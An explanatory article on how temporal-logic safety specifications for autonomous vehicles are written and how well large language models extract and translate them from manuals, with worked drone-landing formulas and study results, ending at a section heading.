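# Using large language models to write formal safety specifications for autonomous systems

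## What a formal safety specification is and why it is hard to write

A formal specification uses a language with an exact mathematical meaning to define how a system must behave. Engineers need one to prove that a drone, car or spacecraft is safe. They also need one to test such a machine automatically, because the testing program needs a criterion for acceptable behaviour. The usual language for autonomous machines is temporal logic, a family of logics for describing change over time. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers that applied mathematical verification to robots, and 90 of them used temporal logic to state the required properties.

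Experts have traditionally written these formulas by hand. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have asked large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write them from manuals, requirements and program code. A difficulty in all of this work is that proving a system meets its specification does not prove that the specification matches what people meant. This difficulty arises even with a single requirement, such as "The drone shall begin landing within 30 seconds of losing its control link."

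### From a sentence to a formula

Temporal logic describes behaviour using traces, which are sequences of system states over time. If a drone logs its condition once a second, the log is a trace with one state per second. Each state determines which atomic propositions are true. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no statement that the logic does not break down further. The landing sentence needs two: `lost`, true while the control link is down, and `landing`, true while the drone is carrying out its landing procedure. The familiar connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) build larger statements from these propositions.

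Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that refer to states along the trace. In the usual convention, the "future" includes the present state. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) gives the four standard operators, which read as follows for the drone.

| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` (next) | p holds in the next state | `X lost`: the link is down one step from now |
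| `F p` (eventually) | p holds in some future state | `F landing`: sooner or later the drone is landing |
| `G p` (always) | p holds in all future states | `G ¬lost`: the link never goes down |
| `p U q` (until) | q holds in some future state, and p holds in every state before it | `¬landing U lost`: the link goes down at some point, and the drone is not landing before then |

"If the link is down, the drone eventually lands" becomes `lost → F landing`. That covers only the first state of the trace, so the whole expression goes inside an "always":

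`G(lost → F landing)`

The thirty seconds are still missing. Plain LTL counts steps and has no clock. With one state per second an engineer could write `landing ∨ X landing ∨ X X landing` and so on up to thirty X's, but at ten states per second the longest term would need three hundred. Metric temporal logic (MTL) avoids this by attaching a time interval to the operator:

`G(lost → F_[0,30] landing)`

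This looks finished and is wrong. The formula sets a new deadline at every moment when the link is down, whereas the sentence sets one deadline, at the moment of loss. Suppose the drone starts to land after 20 seconds, touches down a minute later and sits on the grass with its link still dead. It is no longer landing, nor will it be in the next 30 seconds, so the formula is false on a trace to which nobody would object. "Losing" is an event, and He, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSTL*, have an operator for events: `rise(p)` is true when p holds now and did not hold just before. With it the requirement becomes

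`G(rise(lost) → F_[0,30] landing)`

In words: whenever the control link goes down, there is a moment within the next 30 seconds at which the drone is landing.

### Why the time limit makes it a safety property

In logic, "safety property" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating a property P as the set of infinite traces it allows. P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be extended to any trace in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a trace in P.

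A requirement that a drone start landing within 30 seconds of losing its link is a safety property. If the drone is still cruising after 31 seconds, the log up to that point is enough to establish a violation, and nothing the drone does later can undo it. Without the time limit, the requirement becomes `G(rise(lost) → F landing)`, which is a liveness property. No finite log can violate it, because a drone that has cruised for an hour could still start landing in the next second and satisfy the formula. Testers only have finite logs, so the formula is nearly useless to them.

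Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a requirement to respond within a time limit behaves like a safety property, provided that time advances without bound. Unlike a real clock, the clock in a careless mathematical model can creep towards a thirty-second deadline without ever reaching it, so the model never gets to the moment that would show whether the deadline was missed.

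Many requirements mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, writing "the motors stay off until the pre-flight check passes" with U adds a liveness requirement to what looks like a pure safety property. The check must eventually pass, so a drone that fails its check and stays on the ground forever violates the formula. An engineer who did not know this about U would write a different requirement from the one intended.

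### Measurements and program code

`lost` and `landing` already hide some interpretation of raw sensor data. Signal temporal logic (STL) brings that interpretation into the open, because its atomic statements compare real-valued signals, such as altitude or voltage, with numbers. He and colleagues give an example from motor control: `G(rise(V_Mot = 0) → F_[0,100] G_[0,20] (Spd_Act = 0))`. Whenever the signal V_Mot becomes zero, there must begin, within 100 time units, a stretch of 20 units during which Spd_Act stays at zero. The same nesting would sharpen the landing requirement:

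`G(rise(lost) → F_[0,30] G_[0,5] (descent_speed > 0.3))`

Here "begin landing" means descending faster than 0.3 metres per second for five seconds. Both numbers are invented for the illustration. Having to choose them is a problem in practice too, because the English sentence contains neither.

Specifications for program code usually attach to a piece of the program. A precondition states what must be true when a function starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it returns. An invariant must hold throughout, or each time the program reaches a certain point. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how a postcondition can resolve an ambiguous request. A programmer asked to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might return 1, 2, 3, 4, or might drop the repeated number altogether and return 1, 3, 4. Only the second result satisfies a postcondition that requires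 the output to contain exactly the numbers that occur once in the input.

The landing requirement can also be written as conditions on code. The function that reacts to a lost link could have the precondition that the link is down and the postcondition `deadline = now + 30`. The main control loop would have the invariant "if a deadline is running and landing has not begun, then `now ≤ deadline`". If the invariant holds at the start and every pass through the loop preserves it, the drone cannot miss its deadline. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on this kind of argument, while proofs of liveness properties must show that some quantity keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

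### What engineers do with a specification

The most common use in robotics is model checking, used in 130 of the 181 papers surveyed by Azaiez and colleagues. A model checker takes the formula and a simplified model of the system and automatically searches for a counterexample, which is a trace of the model that breaks the formula. The engineer can study any counterexample it finds. If the search is complete and finds none, the property holds for every behaviour of the model. Theorem proving, used in 18 of the papers, gives a similar guarantee by logical deduction, often with an expert guiding it.

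A formula can also serve as a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test run passed or failed. This matters most in fuzzing, where a program runs the real software on so many generated inputs that no human could judge each run. Fuzzing can't show that the software satisfies the formula on inputs it never tried, but it tests the actual software, while a model checker analyzes only a model of it.

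Finally, a runtime monitor evaluates the formula while the vehicle operates and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, describes such monitors for two of NASA's unmanned aircraft, Swift and DragonEye, and recommends using the same specifications from early design through flight. This reuse saves labour, but it also carries any mistake in a formula into every later stage.

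### Three levels of correctness and two directions of error

A formula can be correct in three increasingly demanding senses. It is *well-formed* if it follows the grammar of the logic. `G(rise(lost) → F_[0,30])` is not well-formed because F has no operand, an error any parser will catch.

A specification is *faithful to the text* if it means the same as the document. `G(rise(lost) → G_[0,30] landing)` parses, but one wrong letter, the second `G`, changes the requirement so that the drone must be landing from the instant of loss and throughout the next 30 seconds.

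It is *faithful to the intent* if it captures what people need from the real system. Consider a link that drops out for two seconds and comes back. The sentence and its correct translation agree that the drone must land. Its operators may well disagree, and prefer

`G(rise(lost) → F_[0,30] (landing ∨ ¬lost))`

which lets the drone carry on if the link returns in time. This formula is further from the text and probably closer to the intent. No amount of skill in logic would reveal that; someone has to ask the operators. Lahiri makes the point for software in general: nobody except the user can say whether a specification is correct.

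Zhang, Cho and colleagues similarly grade formulas in *RVSPEC*, a system for generating drone specifications, on syntax, agreement with the documentation and agreement with the behaviour of real vehicles. The last test comes close to measuring faithfulness to intent, but a real vehicle can consistently behave in a way that nobody wanted.

An error of meaning can make a specification *too strong*, so that it forbids acceptable behaviour and causes false alarms, or *too weak*, so that it allows harmful behaviour and leads to missed faults. The original landing formula has both problems. It is too strong for a drone that loses its link while parked in a hangar, where it cannot begin to land. It is too weak for a drone that switches to landing mode for one second and then climbs away, because a single moment of `landing` satisfies it. Fixing one problem can also introduce the other. The amended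 version with `¬lost` tolerates short dropouts, but a link that returns for a moment every 20 seconds would keep resetting the deadline, so the formula would never require the drone to land.

Excessive weakness is the harder of the two to notice, because it triggers no alarms. Lahiri discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements common to two lists. It required every returned element to appear in both inputs, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The background section of *RVSPEC* also contains a formula that is too weak. It illustrates MTL with a formula that, in the notation used here, is `G(Mode = FLIP → F_[0,2.5] Mode = FLIP)`. This is meant to express that a drone entering its flip mode must switch to that mode within 2.5 seconds. The interval includes the present moment,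 so the formula as printed is true on every possible trace and could never expose a fault.

### Why the work is a bottleneck

Most engineering teams avoid temporal logic, which is unsurprising if even specialists make such slips. Zhang, Cho and colleagues surveyed 20 widely used open-source projects for controlling robotic vehicles and found that 19 state their expected behaviour in ordinary language. The exception was F Prime, a framework for spacecraft software. Anyone who wants to test the other 19 against formulas has to write the formulas first. Two developers of the drone-testing tool PGFuzz spent a full day writing 56. A day is not much, but developers also have to update the formulas as the software changes.

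Rozier reports larger figures from aerospace. In a study of an automated air traffic control design, preparing the inputs took over 100 person-hours, while the model checking itself took less than 10 hours of computing. In a follow-up that compared many possible designs, preparing the inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, while the 1,620 runs took about 135 hours of machine time, averaging about five minutes each. Human effort far exceeded machine time in both studies, although the person-hours include building the system models as well as writing the formulas, so they overstate the time spent on specification alone.

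Formal specifications are hard to write partly because of their source material. Rozier reports that some critical systems never receive a proper set of requirements, that some design processes define them only at the testing stage, and that existing documents mix system descriptions, required behaviour and legal language, sometimes in a single sentence. Writing formal specifications also takes expertise. In *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) note that formal notation requires training and cite an estimate that it often lengthens development by 30 percent.

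The logic itself is hard for beginners. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett gave a well-known example in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999): between the time someone calls an elevator to a floor and the time it opens its doors there, it may arrive at that floor at most twice. Any passenger can understand this rule, but the LTL formula for it contains five "until" operators (U), each nested inside the one before.

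### From patterns to language models

As a remedy, Dwyer and colleagues also proposed a small set of patterns, so that an engineer could look one up, copy its formula and fill in the blanks. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92 percent were instances of these patterns. The landing requirement follows one of the most common, "response", in which one event must always be followed by another. A later study by He and colleagues found a similar regularity in STL, where 112 of 130 published specifications were invariance, response or recurrence properties beginning with "always". People evidently use only a small part of what these logics can express, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate the writing of specifications.

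In a structured English language such as FRETish, from NASA's requirements tool FRET, the engineer writes restricted sentences and software translates each into exactly one formula. The engineer no longer has to write the logic by hand, but must still recast every ordinary sentence in the restricted form, and a wrong choice in doing so produces a wrong formula.

Automatic translators worked directly from ordinary sentences. Beg and colleagues report that one of them, Req2Spec, correctly formalised 71 percent of 222 automotive requirements from Bosch. Translators that learn from examples had few available, because companies rarely publish their requirements and even more rarely publish the matching formulas. To train the neural network in DeepSTL, He and colleagues therefore used a grammar to generate random STL formulas paired with possible English wordings. DeepSTL translated requirements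 well when they followed patterns that were well covered in training, but less familiar phrasing remained a problem.

LLMs gave automatic translation a better starting point, because they are already trained on a great deal of English, code and logic. In nl2spec, an early system from 2023, a model proposes a translation and the user corrects it piece by piece. But Mendoza and colleagues observe that automatic translators tend to produce many more candidate formulas than a human expert would, some of them blatantly wrong, and a person then has to sort through them. Work on the basic translation step continues, for instance in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026).

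In *Integrated Modeling, Verification, and Code Generation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explicitly called for using LLMs in this way for drones. They modelled a drone, its ground station and its remote controller in an architecture description language and wrote the safety properties by hand. One property limited a motor control value to between 1000 and 1500. The verification tool returned a counterexample with the value 1503, which the team traced to a component that could assign anything from 1000 to 2000. They narrowed the component's range, but they had to judge for themselves that the specification was correct, because the tool had shown only that the two ranges disagreed.

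The team named the manual work as the method's main limitation, because such a system needs many safety properties and designers can hardly describe them all by hand. They proposed having LLMs generate the properties and cited PropertyGPT as a precedent, which does this for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The 2024 paper presents this only as a plan for future research and contains no experiment with a language model. PropertyGPT is also an imperfect precedent, because a smart contract's behaviour depends on its code and the transactions it receives, while a drone's behaviour also depends on its mass, sensor noise and wind.

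## Finding the safety requirements in manuals and design documents

Manuals usually mix rules such as "The drone shall begin landing within 30 seconds of losing its control link" with other material, such as wiring instructions and tuning advice, and often state them without the word "shall". Anyone translating these rules into formulas, by hand or with a language model, must first find the sentences that state required behaviour.

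A requirement missed at this step is hard to notice later because there is no formula to check. If a model instead mistranslates a requirement, a parser may reject the formula, a reviewer may compare it with the original sentence, or false alarms may reveal the error. Even when every formula on the list is correct, the list may omit the rule that a drone must land when it loses its link. A fuzzer can then simulate a million missions in which the drone loses its link and keeps flying, and report no violation.

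### What a single prompt finds

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing*, measured how much a model overlooks. They started with 71 documents on the control modules of three open-source projects: ArduPilot and PX4, which fly drones, and Autoware, which drives cars. They kept the 37 that depended least on figures and videos, which averaged 2,966 words. Two researchers in formal methods and software testing independently read these, wrote the requirements as temporal logic formulas and then checked each other's lists. The 603 formulas that both approved became the reference set. The selection favours the models somewhat, because it kept only 5 of the 28 Autoware documents and a requirement that appears only in a diagram could not count as missed.

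In the simplest set-up, the team told the model it was an expert in temporal logic and asked it to extract every requirement the vehicle must satisfy and write each one as a formula. Each model read each document three times, and the team pooled the distinct answers. Of the 603 specifications, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 51.7 percent, GPT-4o 47.1 percent and Llama 3.1 405B 45.4 percent. All three models date from 2024.

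Li and colleagues call this percentage accuracy, but it is usually called recall, the share of the specifications in the documents that the model found. It doesn't count wrong answers, which they report separately as a share of the output. A specification counts as found if it turned up in any of the three tries, so an engineer who runs the prompt once should expect to find fewer, though the study gives no figure for single runs.

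The models missed the most specifications in long manuals. ArduPilot's manual for return-to-launch, the mode in which a drone flies home by itself, contains 44 specifications, more than any other document in the set. Claude and Llama each found 15 of them and GPT-4o found 13. No model got more than 16 right from any manual, whether it contained 25 specifications or 44. The models seem to have given answers of similar length however long the manual was.

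### Marking sentences before translating them

The team attributes this to the single prompt, which requires the model to read a long text and write dozens of intricate formulas in one answer. They therefore split the work into two prompts. First, a script divides the document into sentences and labels each with a section number and a sentence number. The model then returns only the number pairs of the sentences that state a specification, which takes a few characters per sentence instead of a line-long formula. The script can discard any pair that does not exist in the document. A second prompt, with one worked example, has the model convert the marked sentences into temporal logic.

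The marking prompt describes the kinds of sentence to look for, and Li and colleagues illustrate each with an example from ArduPilot's manuals. A sentence may give a condition for entering a state ("This mode requires GPS"), a limit on some quantity (a lean angle of at most 45 degrees) or an action that must follow when a mode begins (flying home once return-to-launch starts). It may also describe how the vehicle responds to the pilot. In the example from Drift mode, if the pilot closes the throttle completely in flight, the motors drop to their minimum rate and the vehicle loses attitude control and tumbles. A tester could check that, but it is hardly a safety requirement. Manuals mix what a vehicle should do with what it happens to do, and a formula that followed this sentence exactly would report a fault if the drone stayed level after the throttle was closed.

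| Model | One step: found | One step: share of output wrong | Two stages: found | Two stages: share of output wrong | Return-to-launch manual, found of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 16.6% | 71.6% | 14.5% | 15, then 28 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45.4% | 24.3% | 63.3% | 22.4% | 15, then 39 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 22.6% | 51.4% | 18.8% | 13, then 15 |

These recall figures again pool three tries, this time at marking the sentences. Most of Claude's improvement came from manuals with more than 12 specifications, where its recall rose from 46 to 70 percent and it found 112 of the 120 additional specifications. In manuals with 12 or fewer, its recall rose only from 72 to 78 percent. The two-stage method did worse on a few short manuals, and for Brake mode Claude found 4 of the 8 specifications, down from 7. GPT-4o improved sharply on some manuals, such as the one for Turtle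 mode (from 3 to 9 of 12), but did worse on others and found only 26 more specifications overall, so splitting the task does not help every model equally.

The marking prompt instructs the model to leave out vague sentences because nobody can test them, which may itself lower recall. Omitting them makes sense for testing, but someone should ask the designers about a vague safety sentence such as "land promptly", and the prompt leaves no record of it.

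Both stages need a capable model. When the team gave the marked sentences to DeepSTL, the older translator, recall fell below 8 percent.

### Oversimplified and fabricated formulas

Li and colleagues also looked at what went wrong in the one-step answers and found two recurring faults. They call one of them oversimplification. A manual contains the sentence "It will climb or descend at up to 2.5m/s", from which a model produced two formulas:

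`G(climbing → G(vertical_velocity ≤ 2.5))`

`G(descending → G(vertical_velocity ≥ -2.5))`

The team considers the pair technically correct but wasteful, since one formula would do and the extra one takes up room in the answer. The models tended to write bare thresholds like these rather than rules about modes and sequences of events.

The formula is too strong to be called "technically correct". Because of the inner `G`, a drone that has climbed once may never again rise faster than 2.5 m/s, even if the pilot later switches to a mode with a higher limit. The formula would therefore raise false alarms for the rest of the flight. Something like `G(in_this_mode → -2.5 ≤ vertical_velocity ≤ 2.5)` is shorter and closer to the manual's meaning.

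The other fault is fabrication, where the formula contains details that the document lacks. ArduPilot's follow mode makes a drone trail another vehicle, and the manual has a line about a parameter, FOLL_BEHAVE, that "controls whether follow points in the same direction as lead vehicle or towards it". From this a model wrote:

`G(follow_mode ∧ FOLL_BEHAVE = 0 → X(vehicle_direction = leader_direction))`

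`G(follow_mode ∧ FOLL_BEHAVE = 1 → X(vehicle_direction = towards_leader))`

The sentence contains no numbers. According to Li and colleagues, the parameter has more than two settings; 1 makes the drone face the leader, and 2 points it the same way as the leader. So the model guessed one value correctly and the other wrongly, and a reader can't tell from the formulas which is which. The model also invented the `X`, which requires the drone to finish turning by the next state, a tenth of a second later at ten states per second. ArduPilot's *Follow Mode* page lists the parameter as FOLL_YAW_BEHAVE and also describes it without values, so an engineer who needs them has to look elsewhere.

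The two-stage method offers some protection against fabrication because it presents each formula with its source sentence. A reviewer who sees the line about FOLL_BEHAVE beside a formula containing a 0 can ask where the 0 came from. If the model misses a requirement, there is no such pair to review, so the reviewer has to read all the sentences in the manual that the model left unmarked.

Another model cannot yet do that job well. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf LLMs as reviewers of requirements, using the quality criteria of INCOSE, the international systems engineering society. The models missed a median of 89 percent of correctness defects and were also highly unreliable at detecting incomplete requirements.

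### A pipeline with a filter in the middle

The problem persists with a newer model. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro on descriptions of three settings where robots work with people: delivering coffee, transporting things under a user's guidance, and running a factory line. They call their pipeline agentic because it coordinates a verification tool and several model calls with separate roles.

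In the extraction stage, the language model turns the free text into a list of single requirements of the form "The robot shall …". Its prompt includes the hand-made lists for the other two settings as examples. A filtering stage then removes requirements that the formal model of the robot cannot express. The translation stage turns the rest into queries for UPPAAL, a verification tool that simulates many random runs of a model and estimates how often something happens. For example, the query `P[<=300](<> delivered)` is used to estimate the probability that the coffee arrives within 300 time units. UPPAAL's compiler checks the grammar of each query, and another call to a language model checks whether the meaning is right.

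Tagliaferro and colleagues wrote 71 requirements by hand as the answer key. The model extracted 55, of which 24 matched the key and 21 matched partly. The study's headline figure for this stage, 81.8 percent, is the share of the model's requirements that matched at least partly. Recall was lower, at 60.6 percent, because 28 of the 71 requirements had no counterpart in the output. The guided-transport case was the worst, with 15 of 26 requirements missing, including constraints on battery charge and human fatigue. Across the cases, the model tended to capture the normal course of the task and miss the surrounding conditions that matter most for safety, such as those that prevent endless loops or detect failures.

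The model also added requirements that the text did not contain, such as a safe following distance for the robot. Such additions are fabrications when judged only on faithfulness to the text. But the operators might well want them, which is a reason to show them to someone before deleting them.

When filtering the requirements, the language model classified 63 of the 71 correctly and wrongly discarded only 3 that the tool could have checked. By the team's count, the tool could not check 19 of the 71, because the formal model does not represent past events or physical damage and assumes that stationary machines never run out of supplies. The filter would therefore remove a rule against damaging the cargo. That rule still applies to the real robot, but it will be lost unless somebody keeps a list of what the filter removed.

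In the translation stage, 69 of 72 queries compiled. Only 25 were identical to the reference queries, but the judging model accepted another 31 as equivalent, bringing the total to 77.8 percent. The paper's abstract gives this number for the pipeline, but the team tested each stage separately on hand-made input, so errors could not carry over from one stage to the next as they would in a real run. If errors were independent, multiplying the three stages' success rates (60.6, 94.2 and 77.8 percent) would leave about 44 percent of the requirements correctly formalized. This is a rough estimate from three small cases, and the 60.6 percent counts partial matches as successes.

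### When the sentence is only part of the requirement

A model that marks every relevant sentence may still miss part of the requirement. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, give an example from satellite control software. A requirement lets the satellite change its operating mode once its angular rates have stayed below 0.15 degrees per second on all axes for 44.8 seconds. The software holds this condition in a variable called `dwCount`, but a reader can learn this only from a table elsewhere in the document. The software's cycle time of 128 milliseconds, which determines how long one "next" step lasts, appears in yet another place.

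Their tool therefore extracts whole paragraphs rather than sentences, along with the interface tables in the PDF. It uses the tables, with help from domain experts, to build a dictionary that links engineering phrases to program variables. A wrong entry would affect every formula that uses the phrase, and entries are easy to get wrong. The paper prints this condition as `dwCount > 44.8s` in the text but as `dwCount <= 44.8s` in its table of examples. On 79 requirements from real spacecraft, the complete tool reached 85 percent precision and 88 percent recall. The requirements in these spacecraft documents are numbered, which makes them much easier to find than those in a drone manual.

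A single sentence can also hold several requirements. In *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi (2026) had models rewrite 98 requirements from ARINC 653, an avionics standard for real-time operating systems. Each rewritten requirement had to follow a fixed template, with any number of conditions followed by exactly one action, so a correct rewrite of the 98 yields 146 requirements. The template also exposes missing information. If the original does not specify who performs an action, they prompted the model to look for the answer in the background material and, if it isn't there, to leave the slot empty and explain why.

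The team compared several kinds of help, including a domain model, which is a structured description of the system's components, their relations and their permitted values. Domain models take experts a long time to build, and the benefit was small. GPT-5.4's overall scores on the two parts of the standard were 0.70 and 0.64 without help, 0.74 and 0.67 with the full domain model, and 0.75 and 0.83 with eight worked examples. Adding background material to the examples lowered the score again. The two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, did worse throughout. Llama once turned a general remark about processes exchanging messages into an instruction to set a particular buffer parameter.

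Darif and colleagues conclude that examples suffice and that domain models may not be worth the effort. However, the overall score leaves out recall, the relevant measure for omissions. On the part of the standard about error handling, GPT-5.4 correctly produced 64 percent of the expected single requirements, both without help and with eight examples, and 85 percent with the full domain model. The evidence is thin, because that part has only 53 requirements and the domain model made no such difference on the other part. Still, the result suggests that background knowledge helps a model identify both duties in a sentence that contains two, even if it does not improve the wording.

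### Requirements that no document states

Some requirements are not in the documents because they may exist only in conversation, or nobody may have thought of them yet. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes an industrial trial, not specific to safety, in which a model recovered every requirement that people had spoken, with 73 percent precision. The model also inferred unspoken requirements. Experts expected about three quarters of these to save time but often could not tell whether they were feasible. The paper recommends treating them as ideas for the next discussion.

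The established way to find unstated requirements in safety engineering is hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what could go wrong and derive requirements that would prevent it. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) explains that, for cars, engineers define the system, analyze its hazards, set safety goals and then derive requirements. In ISO 26262, the relevant standard, the hazard analysis step is named hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers combine each possible malfunction with driving situations, rate the danger of each combination and write a safety goal for those that need one.

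Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 carry out this process from only a description of the function. They first tried automatic emergency braking, and GPT-4 produced sensible hazards without seeing a description, evidently because so much about that function is public. GPT-4 failed the same test on a newer function that avoids collisions by swerving, and they used that function from then on. In any evaluation on a textbook system, the model may likewise draw on public material instead of the description it is given.

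Their pipeline gave the model a separate prompt for each step but used an ordinary script to combine malfunctions with situations, because that step has to cover every combination. Nine safety experts from three companies then reviewed 20 of the resulting hazardous events, without knowing that a model had written them, and made 71 comments. In one event, the model called a truck approaching from the left "a large stationary object" when it rated the severity. One reviewer asked whether the analysis had covered sharp turns.

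The experts disagreed most about how well the model had identified and worded the hazardous events. One gave the lowest mark for completeness because it was impossible to tell how the model had produced the list. When the team asked how to improve, the same expert replied that finding scenarios is more of a craft and that no systematic method exists. Human analyses therefore have this weakness too, and a model's list cannot be required to meet a standard of completeness when nobody knows how to measure it.

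In a later trial, four engineers at a company used an improved version, running on the company's own GPT-4 service, for a function they were developing. They found most safety goals properly structured, though some were irrelevant or covered the hazard only partly. Nouri and colleagues decided against having the model remove the irrelevant goals because it might remove good ones too. One participant preferred a long list with some useless goals to a short list that missed some needed ones.

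Later work has tried to make the coverage more systematic. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) automated STPA, a method that examines a system's commands instead of its broken parts. Each command is checked for harm in four cases: when it is absent, when it is present, when it comes at the wrong time, and when it lasts too long or too short. For the command "begin landing", the 30-second rule covers a landing that never starts or starts late. Checking all four cases also shows that the drone could land on a crowd or break off its descent halfway, which the rule does not cover.

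In this tool, ordinary code creates a slot for each combination of controller, command and question. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also proposes the controllers and commands, so any command it omits gets no slot. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o listed 45. This fourfold difference means that what counts as "complete" depends heavily on the model, though a longer list is not necessarily better. Repeating the analysis with four of the five models gave similar counts for each model, so running one model again is unlikely to reveal what it leaves out.

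*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, with 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5. The models nearly always identified the right people at risk, but they did badly at fitting the chain of events to the situation, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the experts had described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car on a straight road rear-ending the vehicle in front. It left out the distance, which is needed to work out how much time the driver has to react.

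Such details affect the risk rating, which combines how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how well people could avert it. The rating is a class from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. A few fixed rules about speeds and road types scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

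ISO 26262 requires no safety goal for a hazard rated QM, so in a real project, a hazard wrongly given that rating would be dropped before anyone wrote a requirement for it. Wu and colleagues found that the models made this error for 14.9 percent of the hazards that experts had placed in classes A to C. The share rose to 41.0 percent when the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

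## Turning a requirement sentence into a formula

Even a short, clearly marked requirement can have several translations that differ in meaning. One of the 15 Lockheed Martin aviation requirements that researchers use to test verification tools begins "Exceeding sensor limits shall latch an autopilot pullup" and applies when the pilot is not in control, the system has support and the autopilot has not failed. Mendoza and colleagues use it as the running example for ARTEMIS, their tool for translating requirements with an LLM.

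The propositions are easy to identify: `limit` (the readings exceed the limits), `pullup`, `standby` (the pilot is in control), `support` and `fail`. Below, `armed` abbreviates `¬standby ∧ support ∧ ¬fail`. The timing is harder to identify. A pull-up might be required only when the readings first exceed the limits ("upon"), or in every state where the readings exceed the limits ("whenever"). It might also have to occur in the same state ("immediately") or one state later ("at the next point"). The last column of the table shows what each combination requires if `armed` is always true and the readings exceed the limits only in states 2 and 3.

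| Reading | Formula | `pullup` must be true in |
|---|---|---|
| upon, immediately | `G(rise(armed ∧ limit) → pullup)` | state 2 |
| upon, at the next point | `G(rise(armed ∧ limit) → X pullup)` | state 3 |
| whenever, immediately | `G(armed ∧ limit → pullup)` | states 2 and 3 |
| whenever, at the next point | `G(armed ∧ limit → X pullup)` | states 3 and 4 |

If the autopilot needs one control cycle to react to its sensors, a log that records the sensor readings and the autopilot's state in each cycle will violate the "immediately" formulas at every alarm, even though the aircraft is behaving correctly. Whether this happens depends on when the system records its states, which the requirement sentence doesn't specify.

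None of the four formulas fully captures the meaning of "latch". A latch normally stays in position after its trigger has gone, so the pull-up should continue past state 4 until something releases it, but the sentence doesn't specify what. Mendoza and colleagues point out that the phrase is ambiguous about both when the pull-up starts and how long it lasts. The translation they give as plausible, "upon" with "at next point", constrains only one state per alarm, so an autopilot that pulled up for one cycle and then stopped would satisfy it.

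ARTEMIS proposes two triggers and nine timings for this sentence, which combine into as many as 18 formulas. Other tools usually return one formula and differ mainly in how much structure they impose on the model during translation.

### Asking for the formula directly

The simplest method is to give the model the sentence and ask for LTL. Even this works much better than older translators such as DeepSTL. Li and colleagues tested both approaches on 603 specifications from drone and driving manuals. The LLMs produced correct formulas for 51.4 to 71.6 percent of the specifications, and DeepSTL for 5.3 to 7.6 percent, depending on which LLM had marked the sentences. These percentages also count specifications whose sentences were never marked. Of the formulas each system wrote, 78 to 86 percent of the LLMs' were correct, compared with 8 to 9 percent of DeepSTL's.

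Longer sentences are harder to translate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that searches for the Sun and one that manages propulsion. When given only an instruction to translate them, GPT-4o got 49 right (43.8 percent). It found 98.5 percent of the atomic propositions, so it evidently recognized the parts of a requirement but combined them incorrectly.

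One of their examples concerns a spacecraft that navigates with two inertial modules. Its attitude angle must be a weighted average of the two readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o wrote something like

`G(dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps → average)`

whereas the experts' reference formula is

`G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))`

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as wrong because it has no "until" and turns the two exceptions into preconditions. But the reference formula is also flawed. Like the pre-flight check written with U, it requires the awaited event to happen eventually, so a spacecraft that forever navigates correctly on two modules violates it. The English sentence does not require this, and on that trace GPT-4o's formula is closer to the sentence's meaning.

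Their other example is similar. In a certain mode "the output will be set to" one of four navigation computations, and the experts put an F before each option because the system may need time to choose. GPT-4o left out the F's. Its formula might raise a false alarm in the first cycle, whereas no finite log can violate the experts' formula. Some of the 63 failures may therefore be disagreements about sentences that allow both readings, though two examples aren't enough to tell how many.

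### Splitting the sentence into fragments

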